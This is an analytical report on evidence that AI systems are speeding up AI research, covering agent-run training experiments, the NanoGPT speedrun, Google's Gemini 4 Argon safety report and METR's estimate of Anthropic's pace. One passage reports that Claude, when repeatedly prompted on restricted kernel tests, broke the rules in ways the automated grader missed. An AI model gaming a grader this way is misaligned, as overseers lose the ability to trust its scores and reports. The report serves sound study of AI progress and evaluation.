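Luck probably explains only a few of these improvements. About six of 700 worthless changes would appear to be improvements, according to the method Chen, Zhu and Zheng used for their 99 candidates. The result on the larger model is better evidence that the improvements are real, because the agent had not used that model to choose the changes.

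Karpathy measured that result as "time to GPT-2". nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 tests. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours on older chips and cost about $43,000. The agent's changes cut nanochat's time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

However, the baseline was new. The nanochat leaderboard started at 3.04 hours on January 29, and the time had already fallen by a third in the weeks before the agent's first result. As with Klarna's saving, this makes the 11% hard to compare with Google's 1%.

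Others have repeated the experiment with similar results. Belio (2026), of the software company Red Hat, left an agent running for 24 hours. It completed 198 experiments, kept 29 changes and lowered the loss by 2.3%. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs in the cloud, gave an agent 16 GPUs. In eight hours it ran about 910 experiments and lowered the loss by 2.87%, mainly by finding a better width for the model. A Hacker News commenter noted that the 16 GPUs reached the same result as one GPU only eight times as fast, so the agent used twice as much GPU time. These percentages measure how much lower the loss is after five minutes of training, while Karpathy's 11% measures how much sooner a model reaches a fixed standard, so they are not comparable.

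Karpathy predicted that all the leading AI companies would adopt this method, with many agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. He acknowledged that this would be much more complicated at that scale, where there is no single file to edit, but he considered it a matter of engineering. He also said that the agent's discoveries were not yet groundbreaking research.

The prediction is plausible for ideas that work at every model size, but Karpathy's test of transfer only went from one small model to another. The experiment also contains no feedback loop. The agent runs on a model such as Claude, and a faster nanochat doesn't improve Claude unless Anthropic uses the agent's discoveries in its own training.

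### Is it just tuning?

The most common objection is that autoresearch reinvents hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters. For years, researchers have used software to search for good settings. Fortune (2026) reports that critics compared autoresearch to AutoML, an older family of methods that also searches over data and model designs. Karpathy replied that at least one of those methods, neural architecture search, was far weaker than autoresearch.

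*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) raises the same doubt about research agents in general that critics had raised about AlphaEvolve. In Karpathy's case, the changes that Karpathy and others have described publicly are a mixture:

| Change | Round | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the settings of AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that updates the model's parameters) | 1 | Tuning |
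| Regularizing one group of parameters, to stop them from growing too large | 1 | A standard technique that Karpathy had left out |
| Adding a missing scaling factor to attention | 1 | Repair of an oversight |
| Adding a "smear gate", which mixes information from the previous token into each token | 2 | New code, from an existing idea |
| Adding "backout", a new shortcut between layers | 2 | New code, from an existing idea |

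The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions the second and third of these. Karpathy had overlooked both, and a conventional tuner could have found them only if someone had already made the scaling factor and the regularization adjustable. Still, they are small corrections to a familiar design.

On Hacker News, Karpathy called the objection "wrong and short-sighted" because the agent learns from each experiment and can change any part of the code. But he conceded that without more specific instructions, the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". For the second round, he told it to look for ideas in the code of a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. It produced more tuning changes, plus the smear gate and backout, and the time to GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65, another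 8%.

The second round therefore went beyond tuning, but people had already invented and tested both additions. Karpathy also had to tell the agent where to look.

### A direct comparison with conventional search

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested the objection directly. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's training code and let conventional search methods adjust them. They also tested agents that could adjust only those settings and agents that could rewrite the code freely. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the researchers ran each of them three times:

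| Method | Average best loss |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent that edits code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| Agent that edits code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| Best conventional method | 0.9768 |
| Conventional method combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

These results support the critics, since a conventional tuner did as well as an agent with one of the best models then available, without the cost of a language model. Ferreira and colleagues write that the agent with Opus 4.6 "still falls short", but a tie is a fairer description, because its average was only 0.0002 behind and individual runs of each method typically varied by ten times that much.

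The agents had no access to papers or other projects, so they could not borrow ideas as Karpathy's agent did in its second round. The researchers also gave the conventional methods some help by choosing a sensible range for each setting.

The best-performing method combined a conventional search algorithm, CMA-ES, with a language model that could replace the algorithm's suggestion in 30% of the trials. In one case, the algorithm suggested a type of attention that uses a lot of memory, and the language model switched to a type that uses less and worked better. The language model contributed knowledge about language models that the algorithm lacked, and the algorithm kept track of past results, which the smaller language models did badly.

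Better base models usually found better changes. When agents could edit the code, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters achieved nothing, Qwen3.5-27B did better, and Opus 4.6 did better still. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

### How gains in the NanoGPT speedrun changed

The contest that supplied the smear gate and backout has a longer record than nanochat. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan created, people compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Each record builds on earlier ones, and the code is public. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record since January 2025:

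| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's record | 39.9 seconds |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

Most records since January 2025 have cut the time by only 1% or 2%, and many by less, but the percentages did not shrink much as the times fell. METR (2026) interviewed two of the most successful contributors, had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records, and concluded that each 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. The effort per 1% hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

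This is surprising, because contributors should find the easiest improvements first. They said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their tools and intuition were improving. METR calls its estimates highly uncertain and doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

The cost had risen sharply before then. METR puts it at about $200 per 1% for the first 18 or so records, less than a tenth of the later figure. Early contributors mostly borrowed techniques others had developed, and once those ran out, contributors had to invent more of their own. Improvements to nanochat were probably still cheap in March 2026, because there were two years of speedrun records to borrow from. If so, the 11% and 8% gains are weak evidence of how fast an agent could improve a training process that already includes the known ideas.

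The later records were much less regular. One cut the time from 67.56 seconds to 39.9 with many changes, including lower-precision arithmetic and a table of common word sequences. Brunborg then cut it by another 83%, more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. He used the machine's idle processors to build a lookup table of the tokens that usually follow a given sequence in the training text, and gave the model the most likely ones as hints.

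So small gains can continue for a long time, and then one new idea can outweigh them all. But Brunborg's model reaches the target partly by using a lookup table, which gives no reason to expect a similar cut in the time a leading AI company needs to train a model. Other speedrun ideas have carried over to large models. Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the third record of Jordan's contest, has since helped train models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

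### Agents enter the speedrun

AI agents were poor at this work in 2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published that year, gave agents the code behind a record and asked them to reproduce the next one, sometimes with a description of the improvement. The best agents of the time struggled with its 19 tasks, even though people had already found every improvement.

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by originality and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person. These came between late 2025 and early 2026, from specialized systems built by four companies. According to Brunborg's list, they cut the record time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, which is typical for records of that period. METR rated none of the ideas as deep, but one agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

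These records deserve attention even though the ideas were ordinary. METR estimates that ideas it rated shallow or moderate account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up that people and agents had achieved by March 2026. Four records are too few to show that agents have fewer deep ideas than people, and METR did not know how much human guidance the agents received or how many attempts had failed.

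In its July study, METR gave six models the same starting point, the 85.56-second record from March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that a second measurement confirmed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the time by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. METR estimates that people would have cut it by about 4% for the same money.

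The agents found their best ideas with little spending, and spending more brought little further improvement. METR estimates that Opus 4.8 was better value than a person up to a budget of about $3,300. That figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. It would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR also thinks its setup wasted money because the agents ran too many experiments.

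The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, but called the work "mostly fiddling with knobs". He called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load training data, the "coolest one". He rejected others as too fragile, such as a rule that froze part of the model once the model came very close to the target loss. His review is good evidence for the tuning objection, since the agents could have changed anything in the code.

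### More computing and newer models

Agents have done better on another track of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings and aim to use as few training steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work by agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of GPU time. The Claude agent set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

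However, the agents were only partly independent. They built on methods that people had published during the contest, and the company's staff intervened about 100 times. Claude repeatedly stopped and waited for instructions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

The company repeated the test in August with 18 models and no internet access, so the agents could not copy new entries. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the agents started from 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5 closed only 8%, but its run lasted about a day.

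A comparison after the first 24 hours is fairer:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at this point, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 may be luck. Both models' lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real. The models mostly tried similar ideas, but the better ones ran more careful experiments. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under earlier conditions, and removed changes that had stopped helping.

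The training data of newer models may also include descriptions of later speedrun methods. METR found signs of this when it started agents from an older record. Prime Intellect again saw no fundamentally new method in any of the runs.

Even so, these results are some of the clearest public evidence that better models are better at improving training code. It is less clear whether the improvements would help build the next model, and Prime Intellect itself is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would work in real model training.

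## Google's 2026 measurements and its chief's claim of self-improvement

Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun show whether AI agents can improve a small training program, but not whether a whole company now develops AI faster. Google tried to measure that in 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October, states the result in a section title: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). On November 29, the Financial Times published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed the lab's recent leap to self-improvement. The two statements seem contradictory, but both could be true if they concern different things.

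### A steady line and one model above it

Google tracks progress with an internal capability index, which reportedly combines results from 123 models on 92 benchmarks. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because scores stop rising once models can solve nearly everything in it. An index can usually avoid this problem by linking benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. If model B beats model A on an old benchmark, and model C beats B on a harder new one, C ranks above A even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. With enough of these overlaps, a statistical method can estimate every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability on one scale.

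The index has reportedly risen by about 0.1 points a month. Because the size of a point is arbitrary, whether the rise is speeding up matters more than its rate. If AI help were making research faster and faster, newer models should score further and further above the earlier trend.

Argon did score above the line. Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That explanation is reasonable for a single high score, because more computing power can improve a model no matter who wrote the training code, and the increase could be a one-time gain.

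AI help also adds to Google's computing power, because AlphaEvolve's scheduling function frees some capacity. Argon may have benefited, but Google has published savings of only about 1% each for its data centers and Gemini's training time, so these probably explain very little of Argon's score.

### AI writes the code and people steer it

The report's second finding on AI research is that "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. It also reports that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

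If the 91% and 88% figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79% of all changes were both mostly AI-written and dependent on repeated human help (91 + 88 − 100). At most 12% went through without that help. Google's engineers therefore seem to have left most of the code-writing to AI while still making many of the decisions themselves.

It may seem odd that AI's share of the work could double in five months without making the line steeper. The formula for the overall saving shows how this could happen. Suppose that writing code takes 20% of the time needed to develop a model, and that a change takes half as long when AI writes most of it (both figures are invented). An extra 47% of changes became mostly AI-written between April and September, so the saving is

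**0.20 × 0.47 × 1/2 ≈ 4.7%**

Development would then be about 5% faster, and the index would rise by 0.105 points a month instead of 0.1. After five months the difference would be only 0.025 points.

The share of code is also a poor measure of research output. It gives a trivial change the same weight as one that makes training much more stable, and it leaves out decisions about which experiments to run.

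Google also reported results on 74 machine-learning engineering tasks. Such tests show what a model can do with a well-defined job, but not how often researchers give it such jobs or how much sooner the next model is ready as a result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research, and proposes tracking the extent of automation alongside its effects on progress and human oversight. Google's report does some of this by presenting the code figures alongside a measure of overall progress.

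### What Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times

Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of his Financial Times interview, reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed the latest leap in the lab's capabilities and the faster pace of its releases to self-improvement. Among English-language accounts, The News International calls self-improvement "a major factor", and Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it "a significant factor".

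Kavukcuoglu gave other reasons for the lab's progress. He said that six or seven months earlier, the lab had worked out which investments it needed, and that these had gradually begun to produce results. He also cited the advantage of having chips, data centers, models and products all within Alphabet, Google's parent company. Investment and computing power are also the reasons Google reportedly gave for Argon's high score, so the interview and the safety report overlap more than the headlines suggest.

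Some of those headlines left out the other reasons. The title of DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") continues with an answer from DeepMind's new chief, "because of RSI". Kavukcuoglu had specifically denied that the change was sudden.

The evidence in Morris's account is mostly about how well the new models are doing. Neon, a mid-priced model released in November, had set daily usage records in Google's coding tool and the Gemini app, though Kavukcuoglu would not give user numbers. Google had also regained the lead in AI rankings that month. These are signs of good products, but they would look the same if people had done all the research. Morris reports no estimate of how much AI help contributed.

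The faster releases are not strong evidence either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they belong to one family, and Google tuned them for different balances of speed and depth. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the first of them on September 30. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that it was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months.

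That gap also makes the leap look bigger. On Artificial Analysis' index, which uses a different scale from Google's, Argon scored 53 and Google's previous large model had scored 30, but the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, almost half of the way. At a constant 0.1 points a month, Google's index would rise by 0.7 points over seven months without a large model release, which can look like a leap even though the pace hasn't changed.

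Argon's score also depends on heavy computation after training. Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens on Artificial Analysis' tasks, compared with 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got the same score. The score is therefore an imperfect guide to progress in research methods, though the token counts don't show how Google trained Argon.

Kavukcuoglu said that Google would never completely give up human supervision, because it could lose control of a superintelligent system. That commitment would also limit how fast a feedback loop could run. If human steering and review took, hypothetically, a fifth of development time, Google could develop models at most five times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. Better models might need less steering, but review time would fall only as much as Google allowed.

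### A broad and a strict meaning of RSI

Much of the apparent contradiction disappears if Kavukcuoglu was using a broad meaning of recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains the term as AI systems helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix errors in their successors. He adds that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the loop runs by itself. Faisal's explanation is close to the broad definition that Google DeepMind researchers use in *From AGI to ASI*.

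In that sense, the Argon report contains plenty of evidence for self-improvement. AI wrote most of the code that Google uses, and some of that code presumably helps to build later versions of Gemini. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the report supports the contribution claim but finds no sign yet that AI has significantly accelerated research as a whole.

Google's executives don't always use the broad meaning. In August 2026, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's huge spending. In *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, Efrati explains the term as AI that can automatically create better versions of itself. Google's own figures don't show that AI has begun to do this, since people still had to help repeatedly with most code changes. But an investor who read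 Kavukcuoglu's remarks with that meaning in mind might think the investment had already begun to pay off.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop about automated AI research, describes a disagreement over what the growing use of AI in research means. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. Google's code figures fit either view. The rise from 44% to 91% suggests fast progress toward automation, but most programmers still use tools they have to guide.

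### Too little time between the two statements

Another possible explanation is that Google's research sped up after it wrote the safety report. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon, and AI's share of the coding had more than doubled since April.

This is unlikely to explain much, because a model takes months to develop. Work done in October could have had only a limited effect on models that Google released by November 18. Kavukcuoglu traced the gains to decisions made six or seven months before the interview, in roughly April or May. Google was already building Argon for much of that time, and the report covers code changes up to September.

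The delay makes the report a weaker guide to the future. The index can score a model only once it exists. If engineers wrote much of Argon's training code in the spring, its score mostly reflects a time when AI wrote far less of Google's code than it did in September. Any acceleration from the summer's tools would show up mainly in later models. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next generations of Gemini. That could matter more than writing code, because choosing experiments affects how much researchers learn from scarce chips. The effect depends on how much computing power the agents control and whether they choose better experiments than people would.

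So an acceleration may be coming that the index can't yet detect. This would make Kavukcuoglu's claim a plausible forecast, but he was explaining gains that had already happened.

### What the index could miss

Small savings, even several together, could easily go unnoticed in Argon's score on Google's index. If the effective computing power behind the best models, counting better methods as extra computing, grew at a hypothetical rate of tenfold a year, a 1% cut in training time would be worth about a day and a half of normal progress, or 0.005 index points.

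A single saving also lifts the line once without making it steeper. To make it steeper, savings have to arrive faster than they used to. The table shows how far the index would rise above its old trend if AI help increased the pace of progress and the increase lasted:

| Increase in pace | Extra points after 6 months | Extra points after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
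| 100% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

How soon Google would notice depends on how much individual models vary around the line. If they typically landed within 0.2 points of it (again an invented figure), a 10% increase would take 20 months to stand out from that variation, and a doubling would take two months. METR estimated roughly a doubling for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, and Google's index could probably detect a change of that size if it had lasted several months.

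The report is therefore decent evidence against a large and lasting acceleration before Argon, but weak evidence against a small one. AlphaEvolve's savings may have had an effect too small to move the index, but an effect that small could hardly have been a major factor in the leap Kavukcuoglu described.

### Incentives on both sides

Kavukcuoglu gave the interview at a difficult time for Alphabet's investors. In October the company lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day, after investors reacted warily to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading lab, and Gemini researchers hung the report by their desks as motivation. A chief executive in that position has good reason to present the recovery as the start of continuing progress, and self-improvement is a more appealing explanation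 to investors than a larger computing budget.

The safety report may be biased in the other direction, because a company may prefer to find that it has not reached thresholds that call for extra precautions. Google's safety policy calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and two of them concern AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Argon's model card lists both the automation and the acceleration threshold as "CCL not reached". As of October, FutureSearch put the chance that Google would report crossing a threshold of this kind before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%.

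Despite that possible bias, the report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's claim as evidence of the overall pace. It compares models over time and includes figures that count against its own conclusion, such as the rapid rise in AI-written code. Kavukcuoglu may know of results that the report leaves out, but readers can't evaluate them.

### Help that keeps a trend going

The index compares Google's pace with its own past, but AI's contribution is the difference between Google's pace and what the pace would have been without AI. If research keeps getting harder, that contribution can be large even when the line is perfectly steady.

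An invented example shows how. Suppose that each index point takes twice as much research effort as it did a year earlier, because of diminishing returns. Google increases its researchers and computing power by 60% a year, and AI help makes all of that effort 1.25 times as productive each year. The pace of progress is the total effort divided by the effort that each point requires:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
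|---|---|---|---|
| Effort needed per point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Researchers and computing power | 1 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| Multiplier from AI help | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Pace with AI help | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pace without AI help | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

After two years the line is as steep as before, but progress would have slowed by more than a third without AI. Google's report would be right that research had not sped up, and Kavukcuoglu would be right that AI was a major factor in the gains. The line would get steeper only if the multiplier grew by more than 25% a year.

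In the NanoGPT speedrun, better tools and intuition also seem to have made up for good ideas becoming scarcer. But people made most of that progress, so the speedrun shows only that the two effects can balance, not that AI balances them at Google.

This is the most promising way to reconcile the two statements, but it needs separate evidence of how much harder the research has become. Without that evidence, anyone can explain a steady line by assuming that research became harder at just the right rate, and can then credit AI with as large a contribution as they like.

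Much of what customers saw as a leap may have been several months of ordinary progress arriving in one release, and AI could have helped with all of that progress. But Argon also scored somewhat above the trend, and Google reportedly attributed the excess to computing power and organizational investment. If Kavukcuoglu meant that self-improvement had lifted Google above its usual pace, his explanation conflicts with the one in the safety report.

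Google has the means to settle this. It knows how quickly its research staff and computing power have grown, so it could estimate how much more effort each index point now requires. It could also choose some research projects at random, have those teams use AI tools from a year earlier, and compare how long they take with how long the other teams take. A large difference would show that AI contributes a lot to the index's rise, even if the index never rises any faster.

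## Anthropic's optimization tests and METR's estimate of its pace

Google found no significant speed-up in its research in 2026, but on November 5 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had already published results from tests in which Claude makes code run tens or hundreds of times as fast. METR's smaller number is far more relevant to recursive self-improvement because it concerns the pace of the whole company's progress.

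### The kernel test and the training test

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes two optimization tests. In one, Claude tries to make a kernel run as fast as possible. In the other, it speeds up code that trains a small language model using only CPUs. According to Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the training code, which must keep passing the same correctness checks.

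Both scores are speed-ups over starting code that Anthropic supplies. The company also estimates how long a skilled person would need to do as well. On the training test, a fourfold speed-up corresponds to four to eight hours of work. On the kernel test, a speed-up of 4 corresponds to one hour, 200 to eight hours, and 300 to 40 hours. Anthropic gives newer scores in its card for Claude Opus 5, including some for a harder training test:

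| Model | Kernel test (best attempt) | Training test (average) | Harder training test (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | – | about 3× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 252× | 16.5× | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | – | about 52× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 372× | 50.7× | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 431× | 69.6× | 8.4× |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 449× | 68.5× | 14.2× |

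Anthropic designed these tests to rule out danger. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it lacked skills needed to speed up AI research substantially. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can speed up research that much, because the tests cover only short, well-defined jobs. By mid-2026, Claude had passed the human thresholds on almost all of the tests, and Anthropic stopped relying on them for safety decisions.

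The company also had to discard two versions of the kernel test that forbade certain kinds of optimization. The software running the test kept prompting Claude to look for further improvements, and Claude often responded by breaking the rules in ways the automated grader didn't catch. As a result, the scores reflected both skill and willingness to ignore instructions. Anthropic kept the version without those restrictions, so this problem does not affect the scores in the table.

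### Why a factor of 449 does not carry over to production

The kernel was slow to begin with. Anthropic estimates that an expert would make it four times as fast in the first hour and 200 times as fast after eight hours, but would need 32 more hours to gain a further factor of 1.5. Opus 5's score of 449 is therefore about 2.2 times what an expert would achieve in one working day. That is impressive, but most of the gain comes from removing waste that any expert would quickly remove.

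The harder training test shows the same effect. It starts from already-optimized code and uses a more neutral prompt, and Opus 5's score falls from 68.5 to 14.2. If the starting point is the expert solution that was already four times as fast as the original code, Opus 5's final code was about 57 times as fast as the original (4 × 14.2). That code may have been almost as fast as its code on the easier test, although the score was about a fifth as large.

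Production code leaves far less room for improvement. In METR's July test on the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by only about 1.5%. A model of the same generation can thus make neglected training code 50 times as fast but barely speed up code that is already well tuned.

The size of the speedup would hardly affect the overall saving. If a kernel took 10% of a training run, making it 200 times as fast would save 9.95% of the run, and making it 449 times as fast would save 9.98%. Opus 5 would have almost no advantage over the expert's day of work, except that it might achieve the saving sooner.

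Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the training result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". It recommends comparing models with each other and with people on the same code. Read that way, the rise from 3 to almost 70 in little more than a year is good evidence that Claude became much better at optimization. It doesn't show how many worthwhile optimizations remain in Anthropic's own code, or how much of the company's progress depends on finding them.

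### How METR measured the total pace

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

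The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research organization Epoch AI. Like Google's internal index, it combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR fitted one trend to the models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to later models. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

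Estimating a trend requires many models because a single score is imprecise. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) estimates the recent trend at about 29 points a year. At that rate, the interval spans almost four months of progress.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers analyze the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the finding. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would not weaken the finding.

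Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This measure can't separate the effects of improvements in training code from those of better data or new training methods, so it doesn't show how much optimizations like those in Anthropic's tests contributed.

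### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI help contributes 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI help. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

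AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total pace.
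2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so the researchers have to get four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the necessary factor rises with time. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10.

This is the formula for the overall saving applied on a larger scale, where AI speeds up one input and the others limit the total. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, close to her estimate, but such reports are weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and framing, and cited earlier research showing that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic itself thought that a median estimate of 4,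 from 130 research staff in March, was probably somewhat too high.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

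There are still reasons to trust METR's judgment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. But trust in METR is a poor substitute for evidence, particularly when there are several other explanations besides the proposed cause.

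### Compute, staff or checkable tasks

Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, does not account for the acceleration. A company's records can settle this fairly directly, so METR's confidence deserves considerable weight. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has also attributed most recent gains to better algorithms.

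Hiring is an even less likely explanation. Cotra writes that the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate, and she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it added. To explain the speedup in her model, extra staff alone would have had to multiply the amount of research work several times over in about a year.

A more serious problem is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and companies increasingly train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning (RL), which reinforces the attempts that succeed. RL improves scores on checkable tasks the most, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks but much more slowly than that on work that is harder to grade. METR accounts for this by limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but many headlines left that condition out.

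In a November 2026 comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with RL to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale RL a year later.

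This is the best of the rival explanations. It fits METR's view that causes other than AI help mattered in late 2025, and it explains why including every company's models gives a smaller increase. But it explains the start of the faster trend better than its continuation, and METR's 80% figure is about the current pace. Still, a one-time change in training methods could also keep the pace high for a year or more, so we can't distinguish the two explanations using the public scores.

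The line could also look steeper because of one unusually good model. Anthropic's Mythos models scored well above the earlier trend, and Mowshowitz grants that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which continue to rise too quickly to fit that pattern. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay found that a compromise, a jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well.

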